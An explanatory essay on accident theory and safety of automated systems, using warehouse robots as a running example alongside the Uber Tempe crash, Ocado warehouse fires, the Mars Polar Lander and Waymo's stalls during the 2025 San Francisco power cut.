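Adding guards increases false alarms, as *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out for cars in which any of several monitors can trigger the fallback. Suppose that each guard on a warehouse robot stops it needlessly once every 100 hours. With ten such guards per robot, a zone of 40 robots would have four needless stops an hour. Correct alarms also interrupt work. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested a robot arm that locks its joints when a monitor raises an alarm, which protects the arm's surroundings but leaves the task unfinished. Without the stop, 83 of 180 faulty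 runs left the safe region.

Warehouse managers would see the needless stops every day but almost never see the accidents the guard prevented, so they would be under pressure to make the guard less sensitive, delay its response or disconnect it.

### People as a protective layer

A human supervisor's effectiveness also depends on which hazards the automation leaves for them to handle. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the remaining tasks and monitor the machine. When the machine fails, typically in unusual conditions, the operator has to take over. By then their skills have declined through lack of practice, and they may not know what the machine was doing just before it failed.

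Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Ironically, the most successful automation, which rarely requires operators to intervene, may require the most spending on their training.

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem. They want to remove human drivers because drivers cause most accidents, yet many designs call on a human when the automation reaches its limits. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes this as seemingly paradoxical. In a warehouse, a supervisor who once redirected robots several times an hour might now do so once a month, and only when the planner has already failed.

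*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from several professions on automation bias, alert fatigue and deskilling. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly, alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after too many unimportant ones, and deskilling is the loss of ability through disuse. A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. For example, detailed explanations are meant to help doctors judge an AI's advice, but they can overload a busy doctor, who then accepts the advice.

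Experiments have measured some of these effects. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent. Experience helped readers catch wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced were poor at it.

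Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of deskilling among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors detected a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the introduction to 22.4 percent after it. Other changes between the two periods may explain part of the decline.

Drivers also need time to take over. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A car at 70 kilometres an hour travels roughly 40 metres in 2 seconds and 500 metres in 26. Drivers respond faster to an urgent alarm, but this helps only if the system raises the alarm in time.

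Less automation would not necessarily be safer. A controller that leaves its supervisor one hazard a month to catch may cause fewer accidents than one that leaves a hundred, even if the supervisor catches a much smaller share. But it is a mistake to measure a supervisor's performance with today's robots and assume it will be the same with better ones.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

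| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
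| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible.

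Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and began a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 kilometres an hour. By a rough calculation, braking at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 28 kilometres an hour, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

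The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems used radars on the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

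That left the operator, who had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times and was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for most of the last six seconds before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down.

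Until about five months earlier, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. After a new tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the video. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year, so they had reason to suspect that others were doing the same.

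The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator's distraction was decisive, but Uber had made the car depend on her alone. It delayed the software's braking because she was there to take over, and it disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking to avoid a conflict with the software. She also had less reason to watch the road as the software drove more reliably.

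After the crash, Uber moved its radars to other frequencies and kept the Volvo's braking active. It also removed the one-second delay, returned to two operators and installed a system that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its top test speed from 72 to 40 kilometres an hour, so the result does not show that the delay was unnecessary at the original speed.

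### When more layers make a system less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards can backfire. His main subject was security at nuclear sites, where hiring more guards raises the chance that one of them is working for a thief or terrorist. An added safeguard can also cause an accident directly. In 1966, a metal plate installed as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

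Sagan's other two mechanisms are that people may do less when they know someone else is also watching, and that they may use extra protection to justify taking more risk. For example, if a warehouse company fitted a better scanner and then raised its robots' top speed from 2 to 3 metres per second, each robot's stopping distance would rise from 1.2 metres to about 2.55, using the same illustrative brakes as before.

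Protection can also decline without anyone deciding to take more risk. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how, under constant pressure, staff look for easier ways to work and managers look for savings, and both gradually move the organisation closer to the point where accidents happen. Layers of defence hide this movement, because if one stops working, the others usually prevent any visible consequence. Whether one person's shortcut is dangerous may also depend on shortcuts that other people have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen saw this pattern, rather than a coincidence of independent failures, in disasters such as the 1984 Bhopal gas leak.

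The decline can stay hidden for a long time. If a hazard arises once a week and three independent layers each fail one time in ten, an accident happens about once in 19 years. Disconnecting one layer shortens the average interval to about two years, so the warehouse's managers could easily see a year without an accident and conclude that the layer was unnecessary. Uber's test cars, for example, had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

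There is evidence that layers still help on average. In a simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the guard prevented at least 54 percent of crashes with every version of the network at every level of traffic, although the guard could not cause crashes in that simulation. Volvo's simulation suggests that leaving the car's factory-fitted automatic braking on would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. Sagan claimed only that redundancy may help less than engineers expect and sometimes do harm.

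People's reactions can cancel a layer's benefit more easily when its coverage is low. If a guard resolves 90 percent of hazards and causes no accidents itself, hazards would have to become ten times as frequent before the warehouse was worse off than without it. At 60 percent coverage, they would have to become 2.5 times as frequent. At 20 percent, an increase of a quarter would be enough, and a modest rise in the robots' speed might cause that. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest for layers with low coverage that people believe to be effective.

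## How complexity and coupling cause accidents without a broken part

Sagan's doubts about redundancy build on Perrow's theory of normal accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident, Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may be very rare.

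### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow classifies systems by interaction and by coupling. In a linear system, parts affect one another in an expected order. For example, a breakdown in the middle of an assembly line will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. In a complex system, parts that seem unrelated can affect one another. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a problem can spread between stages that are far apart.

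The less slack a system has, the more tightly coupled it is. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed section before it damages the rest.

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article from 2001, lists the traits that distinguish these systems. The table gives the main ones, with warehouse examples added.

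| Dimension | Linear or loose | Complex or tight | Warehouse example of complexity or tight coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Parts stand apart | Parts stand close together | Robots pass one another with little room |
| Interaction | Each connection has one use | Several functions share a connection | One wireless network carries jobs, positions and stop commands |
| Interaction | Few feedback loops | Many feedback loops | Congestion changes the routes, and the new routes move the congestion |
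| Interaction | Direct information | Indirect information | The supervisor sees only the positions that robots report |
| Coupling | Work can wait | Work cannot wait | Chilled food must reach a truck before it leaves |
| Coupling | Several ways to reach the goal | Only one way | All goods pass through a single aisle |
| Coupling | People can improvise substitutes | Only planned substitutes work | Nobody can fetch goods by hand from a storage block without aisles |

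Perrow then places systems on a chart with four quadrants:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

In Perrow's scheme, a warehouse with a few robots and wide aisles is similar to an assembly line. If the company adds robots, narrows the aisles and lets one fleet manager direct everything, the warehouse becomes more like a nuclear plant. Perrow's most drastic advice is to abandon some systems, but it applies only to those that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. Few warehouses could do either, so the theory is more useful there as a guide to design than as a reason to abandon them.

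### Why Perrow considered some accidents unavoidable

The argument starts from the premise that nothing people build or run is perfect, so designers add alarms, spare parts and other safeguards. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, defeating the safeguards and confusing the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

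Perrow's main example is Three Mile Island, where four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training by cutting back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow believes all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

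Engineers cannot check every combination of parts in advance because there are too many. Suppose a zone of 40 robots has 400 important parts, ten in each robot. Those parts form 79,800 possible pairs and more than a billion possible groups of four. Hardly any of these combinations could cause an accident. In a linear system, engineers can work out which ones matter, but in a complex system they cannot safely ignore the rest.

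Adding safeguards also adds parts. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which set out the theory, warns that typical precautions may create new kinds of accident. Coupling and complexity also place conflicting demands on management. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from a central authority that can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by people close enough to notice something odd. A fleet manager can stop 40 robots at once, but a picker may be the only one who smells an overheating battery. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to be both centralised and decentralised.

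### Accidents as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, agrees with Perrow that complexity and coupling increase risk but rejects his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that Perrow was wrong to consider redundancy the only engineering remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or add an interlock, a device that prevents an action while conditions are unsafe. They can do this without predicting every accident, just as lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

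This criticism is fair to Perrow's argument about safeguards but not to all of his advice. His 2001 article also recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and loosely coupled. He expected such changes to reduce efficiency and doubted that companies would accept the loss. Dulac and colleagues likewise describe the choice as a trade-off between safety and other goals, so the two sides disagree more about whether anyone will make these changes than about whether they would work.

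Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Designers set constraints, such as "a robot must not move while a technician is touching it". A controller, which may be a person or a computer, enforces each constraint by issuing commands. It chooses commands based on its picture of the process, which it updates from feedback. An accident can happen if nobody set the necessary constraint, the controller issues the wrong command or acts too late, the machine does not carry out the command, or missing feedback leaves the controller with a false picture.

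The same analysis applies to companies. Uber's managers were controllers who needed to know whether their operators were watching the road. They could have checked the video they had, but rarely did.

STAMP is broader than Perrow's theory because it covers broken parts as well as harmful interactions. But investigators could describe almost any accident as inadequate control once it has happened, so the model is less useful for predicting which systems will have accidents than for finding weak points in a design, which is the purpose of Leveson's STPA method.

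### The Mars Polar Lander and other mismatches

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so the review board could not confirm the cause, but it concluded that the software probably mistook the unfolding of the legs for a landing.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor that detected contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. The software was already reading the sensors, partly to keep the processor's workload constant, and it could record the signal as a touchdown. At 40 metres the software began to use this information, and a recorded false touchdown would have made it shut down the engines at once. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second, and the fall would have increased its speed to about 22 metres per second, roughly nine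 times the planned landing speed.

Engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals. The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until late in the descent, but did not mention that an earlier signal might be false. The programmers therefore had no instruction to discard an earlier signal. A ground test that unfolded the legs could have revealed the problem, but the sensors had faulty wiring at the time. After correcting the wiring, the team repeated the landing part of the test but not the unfolding.

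In Leveson's terms, the missing constraint was that the engines must run until the lander is on the ground, and the controller's model of the lander's state was wrong because it recorded a landing that had not happened. The sensors and the software each worked as specified.

Whether the lander had a broken part depends on what counts as a part. RVS points out in *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* that the interface between two components is arguably a part too. The lander's interface was certainly defective, but testing the sensors and the software against their separate specifications would not have found the defect. This is the practical reason for distinguishing a system failure from a component failure.

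Mismatches can also develop after a system enters service. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of machines that combine computing with physical processes, gives the example of a drone that becomes unstable under a new load because nobody has adjusted its control settings. Even changing how often a controller takes readings can make a stable machine unstable.

The arithmetic is simple for a warehouse robot that corrects its sideways drift from a lane. Suppose it steers back at a speed equal to K times its distance from the lane, and holds that speed until its next reading, T seconds later. Its distance from the lane then changes as follows:

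new distance = (1 − K × T) × old distance

Suppose K is 15 per second. If the robot takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the multiplier is −0.5, so the robot overshoots each time but its distance from the lane halves with every correction. If a busy processor stretches the interval to 0.15 seconds, the multiplier becomes −1.25 and each overshoot is a quarter larger than the last. A robot that starts 2 centimetres off its lane is almost 19 centimetres off after ten corrections, or 1.5 seconds. The error grows even though the steering program follows its formula exactly and the processor is only slow.

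### What learned components add

Engineers can specify what a conventional component must provide to another, such as a distance accurate to within 5 centimetres. A learned component usually comes with an average score on a test set instead. The components that use its outputs may come to depend on patterns in its behaviour that nobody recorded.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google summarised the problem as "changing anything changes everything". The weight a network learns to give each input depends on how all its inputs vary together. If engineers add, remove or recalibrate one input and retrain the network, the weights on the others change too. This entanglement extends across models when one takes another's output as input.

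In this illustration, a robot's perception component underestimates every distance by 20 percent. Engineers trained the planner on these estimates, so it learned to multiply them by 1.25. The two errors cancel, and the robot works well. The perception team then corrects its component, which scores better on every test. But the planner still multiplies by 1.25, so it now treats a picker 2 metres away as 2.5 metres away.

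A heavily loaded robot that needs 2.2 metres to stop from full speed would start its stopping procedure with only 1.76 metres left. With the braking figures used earlier, it would hit the picker at about 0.9 metres per second. A guard with its own scanner could still prevent this collision.

Feedback can make such effects harder to trace. Suppose a fleet manager predicts congestion in one aisle and sends robots elsewhere. The aisle stays quiet, and the next version of the model, trained on those records, learns that it is always quiet. That version sends many robots there and causes the congestion that the first version had avoided.

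Combining several components in one large model does not remove the interactions between them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that treating a foundation model as a single component hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions behind it. They point out that benchmarks for accuracy, fairness or robustness measure properties of the model, but safety depends on how people and other machines use it.

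Sculley and colleagues described their experience with large software services, not robot accidents. The mechanism follows directly from how networks learn, so it can almost certainly occur in a warehouse, but how often it leads to injuries is unknown.

### Two fires in Ocado warehouses

The British company Ocado runs warehouses where robots travel on top of a grid and lift bins from the stacks below. Unlike the robots in the running example, these robots do not share their workspace with people. Two of these warehouses caught fire, with very different results.

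A robot caught fire while charging at Andover in Hampshire at 1.41 am on 5 February 2019. Ocado traced the cause to an electrical fault in a first-generation charging unit, which set the robot's plastic lid alight (Euronews, 2019). This was an ordinary component failure. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes the later stages of the fire.

The automatic air-sampling detection system did not detect the fire. An engineer saw it at 2.15 am, and staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2.26 am, but staff turned them off for five minutes, during which the fire grew significantly. They turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service when they realised the fire was still burning, about an hour after it had started.

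The layout made the fire much harder to fight. The building held two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, packed with goods and not meant for people to enter. In a traditional warehouse, the aisles for forklift trucks also separate the racks. Firefighters at Andover could not reach the centre of the fire, and the building was a total loss after four days. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* put the cost to Ocado at £100 million. The fire service's second report, *Presentation* (2019), concluded that once the late call and the sprinkler shutdown had let the fire grow, firefighters could not have saved the building.

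The second fire broke out at Erith in south-east London on 16 July 2021, after three robots collided. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) put the damage at less than 1 percent of the grid. But the fire was deep in the building, and about 100 firefighters took around thirteen and a half hours to bring it under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021).

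| | Andover, 2019 | Erith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Electrical fault during charging | Collision of three robots |
| Layout | Dense grids without access for people | Dense grids with bins up to 21 deep |
| Detection | Automatic system failed | No failure reported |
| Response | Sprinklers off for five minutes, first call after about an hour | Sprinklers worked, about 800 staff left before firefighters arrived |
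| Result | Total loss | Less than 1 percent of the grid damaged, site reopened two days later |
| Role of AI | None reported | Unknown |

Ocado partly credits the better result at Erith to fire protection it added after a 2019 safety review. This is plausible, since the company had removed the robots' plastic lids and added detectors after the Andover fire. But the Erith fire also started around midday, when the building was fully staffed, which may also have helped.

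AI had no known part in starting the Andover fire. At most it contributed indirectly, because software that coordinates hundreds of robots makes it practical to store goods so densely.

The Erith case is less clear. *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine *Ingenia*, describes a machine-learning system that directed more than 1,700 robots on each of two grids. The robots passed one another at 8 metres per second with gaps of less than 10 millimetres. The system contacted each robot ten times a second, so a robot moving at that speed covered 80 centimetres between contacts.

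A separate rule was meant to prevent collisions by letting a robot enter a square only with clearance, after the previous robot had reported leaving. If this rule worked, even a bad plan from the AI could not make two robots collide, so something other than the plan must also have gone wrong. A robot might have overrun its square because of worn brakes, or reported leaving a square it still occupied. Ocado gave no reason for the collision in its statement, and there is no basis for blaming the AI. The cause still matters because AI software now plans the movements of more than 17,000 robots in Ocado's warehouses, according to Ocado Group (2026).

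Both fires are evidence for the danger of tight coupling, but neither is a good example of a normal accident in Perrow's sense. With no gaps between the stacks, fire could spread from bin to bin, and the only ways to stop it were those the designers had provided. But at Andover the sequence was easy to understand, and prompt detection, continuous sprinklers or an early call might each have limited the damage.

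### Efficient designs and unexpected disturbances

Physicists have proposed two general explanations for why systems that usually cope with small disturbances sometimes suffer enormous ones. One is self-organised criticality, which Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987 with a computer model of a sandpile. The model drops grains one at a time onto a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple as well. Eventually, the pile reaches a state in which the next grain may do nothing or set off an avalanche across the whole grid. This state is called self-organised because the pile reaches it without anyone adjusting the model.

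The sizes of the avalanches roughly follow a power law, so large ones are rarer than small ones but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. For example, avalanches ten times as large might be ten times as rare. An engineer who had seen only small avalanches would have little warning of a large one.

Carlson and Doyle proposed highly optimised tolerance in 1999 as a theory of systems that are designed rather than grown at random like sandpiles. In their theory, designers place their limited protection where they expect trouble. This makes the system very efficient under expected disturbances but fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in its own design.

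A warehouse with two equal storage zones illustrates the trade-off. Zone A contains the robot chargers and has 100 fires every thousand years, while zone B has one. The company can afford 22 fireproof compartments, and each fire destroys the compartment where it starts. If zone A has a compartments and zone B has b, the expected loss over a thousand years, measured in whole zones, is:

100/a + 1/b, where a + b = 22

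The loss is smallest when the number of compartments in each zone is proportional to the square root of the number of fires there. The square roots are 10 and 1, so the best design has 20 compartments in zone A and 2 in zone B. The table compares this design with an even split, before and after the company moves the chargers to zone B without moving the walls. All the figures are illustrative.

| Compartments | Loss with chargers in A | Loss with chargers in B |
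|---|---|---|
| 20 in A, 2 in B | 5.5 zones | 50 zones |
| 11 in each | 9.2 zones | 9.2 zones |

Under the expected conditions, the optimised design loses 40 percent less than the even split, but after the move it loses more than five times as much. Even before the move, the largest fires in the optimised design are the rare ones in zone B, because each destroys half the zone.

The arithmetic proves that optimisation can create this kind of fragility, but not that it always does. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) showed that designers who give extra weight to large losses can make disasters much less likely. The evidence from real systems is mostly statistical. Carreras and colleagues (2004) found that the sizes of US power blackouts over 15 years had the long, power-law tail expected of a system near criticality, but other mechanisms also produce power laws, so we cannot infer the cause from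 this pattern alone.

Self-organised criticality is still an analogy for robot fleets, since nobody appears to have shown that their failures follow the sandpile model. Highly optimised tolerance fits them better because companies do adjust their layouts to expected conditions. Removing the aisles from a warehouse saves space every day but makes an uncontrolled fire worse. A company can estimate that trade-off without showing that its fires follow a power law.

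### Whether anyone can test Perrow's theory

Perrow's critics object that nobody can measure complexity and coupling reliably. For example, experts disagree about air traffic control. In a 2001 article, Perrow lists the air transport system, including air traffic control, as complex and tightly coupled, but adds that separation rules and narrow routes have loosened the coupling somewhat. Researchers who studied air traffic control as a successful high-risk operation treated it as tightly coupled, while Dulac and colleagues consider it loosely coupled. If experts can classify the same system either way, they can fit its safety record to almost any theory.

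The theory is also hard to refute. If a nuclear plant runs for decades without a serious accident, a defender can reply that normal accidents are rare. If the plant does have one, the defender can blame bad management and still claim that well-run plants are also at risk. Perrow complains that accident investigators blame the conditions they find without checking whether similar plants had the same conditions and no accident, but his own theory is open to the same complaint because it is built mainly on studies of accidents.

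Perrow was more restrained than this criticism might suggest. He did not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He also accepted that the computer failures around the year 2000 stayed isolated, and concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

These concessions make the theory more credible but narrower. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that it explains only a small class of accidents. Kroll and colleagues make the related point that people often describe famous disasters as unforeseeable even though someone knew of the hazard and organisations failed to act. For a warehouse company, the first step is therefore to act on the warnings it already has.

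Frederick Wolf used US oil refineries to test a more modest version of the theory, which is that more complex plants have more accidents than simpler plants of the same kind. He measured complexity from each refinery's structure and found that the more complex refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. Perrow welcomed this work as support for his theory.

The result is useful because Wolf measured complexity separately from accidents. But it does not show that the accidents came from unexpected interactions. A complex refinery also has more pumps, valves and pipes that can leak, so ordinary component failures could produce the same pattern. And because refineries are all fairly tightly coupled, they are a better test of complexity than of coupling. A stronger test would compare plants of similar size and count only the accidents in which several minor failures interacted.

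Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than its main rival did. His cases show that serious interactions occurred even in an organisation with strong reasons to avoid them, but they cannot show how often such interactions occur elsewhere.

### Organisations that run risky systems well

The rival theory came from researchers who studied organisations with good safety records, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid operators. They called these high-reliability organisations and identified four common features: leaders who value safety as much as performance, a culture that combines central rules with local decisions, constant learning from mistakes, and extensive redundancy. If the researchers were right, an organisation could be both centralised and decentralised, which Perrow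 had doubted.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations do not refute Perrow because their systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert flights in bad weather. The researchers who studied these organisations described them as having nearly complete technical knowledge of their operations, whereas Perrow's theory concerns systems that nobody fully understands.

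Dulac and colleagues also question what counts as high reliability. Under one definition, an organisation is highly reliable if it could have suffered a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Almost any organisation that handles something dangerous would qualify, because one could imagine a catastrophe at every moment. Accident rates for comparable activities would be a better measure, and by that measure aircraft carrier landings are fairly dangerous.

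Todd La Porte, one of the researchers who studied these organisations, objected that critics had turned the work into a claim that good management can prevent every accident. He and his colleagues had mainly tried to explain how some organisations perform so well. On that reading, the two theories are compatible, because good management can make accidents rarer even if a system's structure can limit how much it achieves.

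A warehouse company could copy the spacing that air traffic control keeps between aircraft more easily than it could copy its staff's technical knowledge. Dulac and colleagues noted in 2011 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, which gave its staff time to learn how the system behaves. If a warehouse company retrains its fleet management software every month, its supervisors have only a few weeks to learn how each version behaves.

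## Shared dependencies in fleets and supply chains

A company that retrains its fleet software every month installs each new version on every robot. A mistake in one version can cause robots that never interact to fail on the same day.

### How separate vehicles become coupled

Vehicles can be coupled without touching or communicating, because they depend on the same things. The table gives five common examples.

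| Shared dependency | How it can stop many vehicles | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Every vehicle makes the same mistake in the same situation | After an update, every robot treats a wet floor as an obstacle |
| Cloud service | Vehicles that need the service stop when it fails | Robots receive no jobs while the fleet manager's server is down |
| Map | One wrong entry misleads every vehicle | A new map shows a closed aisle as open |
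| Remote staff | Many vehicles ask for help at once and have to queue | One supervisor has to restart 40 robots |
| Road | A stopped vehicle blocks those behind it | A robot stops in the only aisle that leads to the dock |

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled almost 4,000 cars twice within about two months in 2026. The first recall came after cars drove into floodwater (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). The second came after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Human drivers make both mistakes too, but one driver's mistake does not reveal the same weakness in thousands of others. However, a company can correct a whole fleet with one update.

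Identical software can also lead vehicles to compete for the same space. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine AI agents that had the same information and chose between two options. With some models, all nine made the same choice. Giving each agent a different number raised average completions from 6.0 to 7.25 with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. Giving all nine the same number helped much less or made the result worse, and two other models showed no significant change. In a warehouse, 40 robots that run the same planner and receive the same congestion report might all take the same detour.

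### Waiting times near full capacity

Shared staff couple vehicles through a queue. Suppose that one supervisor helps robots that get stuck, in the order in which they ask. Requests arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average of s. The load ρ (rho) is the share of the supervisor's time that the requests take up. The average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is then:

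W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The formula follows from counting the requests ahead of a new one. Requests arrive at a rate of ρ/s, and each spends W + s in the system, so the system holds (ρ/s) × (W + s) requests on average. Each needs another s of the supervisor's time, so a new request waits W = ρ × (W + s). Solving for W gives the formula.

| Load | Average wait, in service times | Wait if a request takes 2 minutes |
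|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 3 hours 18 minutes |

At 95 percent load, the supervisor has only 5 percent of their time free to clear any backlog that builds up by chance. Adding 20 percent more robots to a zone at 80 percent load would raise the load to 96 percent and the average wait from 4 service times to 24.

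A large team keeps waits much shorter in normal conditions. If 70 operators share one queue at 95 percent load, the average wait is only about a sixth of a service time, because one of them is usually about to become free. But because waits stay short, managers get little warning that the team is near its limit. Once requests arrive faster than the team can answer them, the queue grows whatever the team's size.

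An event that affects many vehicles can push a team of operators past its capacity in seconds. Suppose 70 operators can each handle one request a minute, and a power cut makes 1,000 cars in one city ask for help at once. If the operators also keep up with 50 requests a minute from other cities, they have capacity for only 20 more each minute and need 50 minutes to clear the backlog.

The problem gets worse if each car drives for ten minutes after its answer and then stops at another dark traffic signal. The operators can still answer only 20 of these cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 50 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for 40. If the operators instead answered all requests in the order they arrived, cars in cities with working signals would have to wait too.

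### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at dark signals and in traffic lanes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they can proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

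SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, said that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA also reported over 1,500 stalled cars, but this figure probably counts some cars more than once. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and one car could stop several times.

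Firefighters can phone Waymo and ask for a remote operator to move a stalled car. If they cannot get through, or the operator cannot move it, they have to move it themselves. City dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times during the power cut, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing in March that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls. The surge therefore led to a common cause failure of the two ways of reaching a remote operator, through the car and by phone.

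The backlog explanation is plausible because it fits the city's evidence and, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative repeated it to the state regulator. But outsiders cannot fully check it, because the company has not disclosed how many requests it received or how long cars waited. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio may be ample on a normal day, when few cars need help at once.

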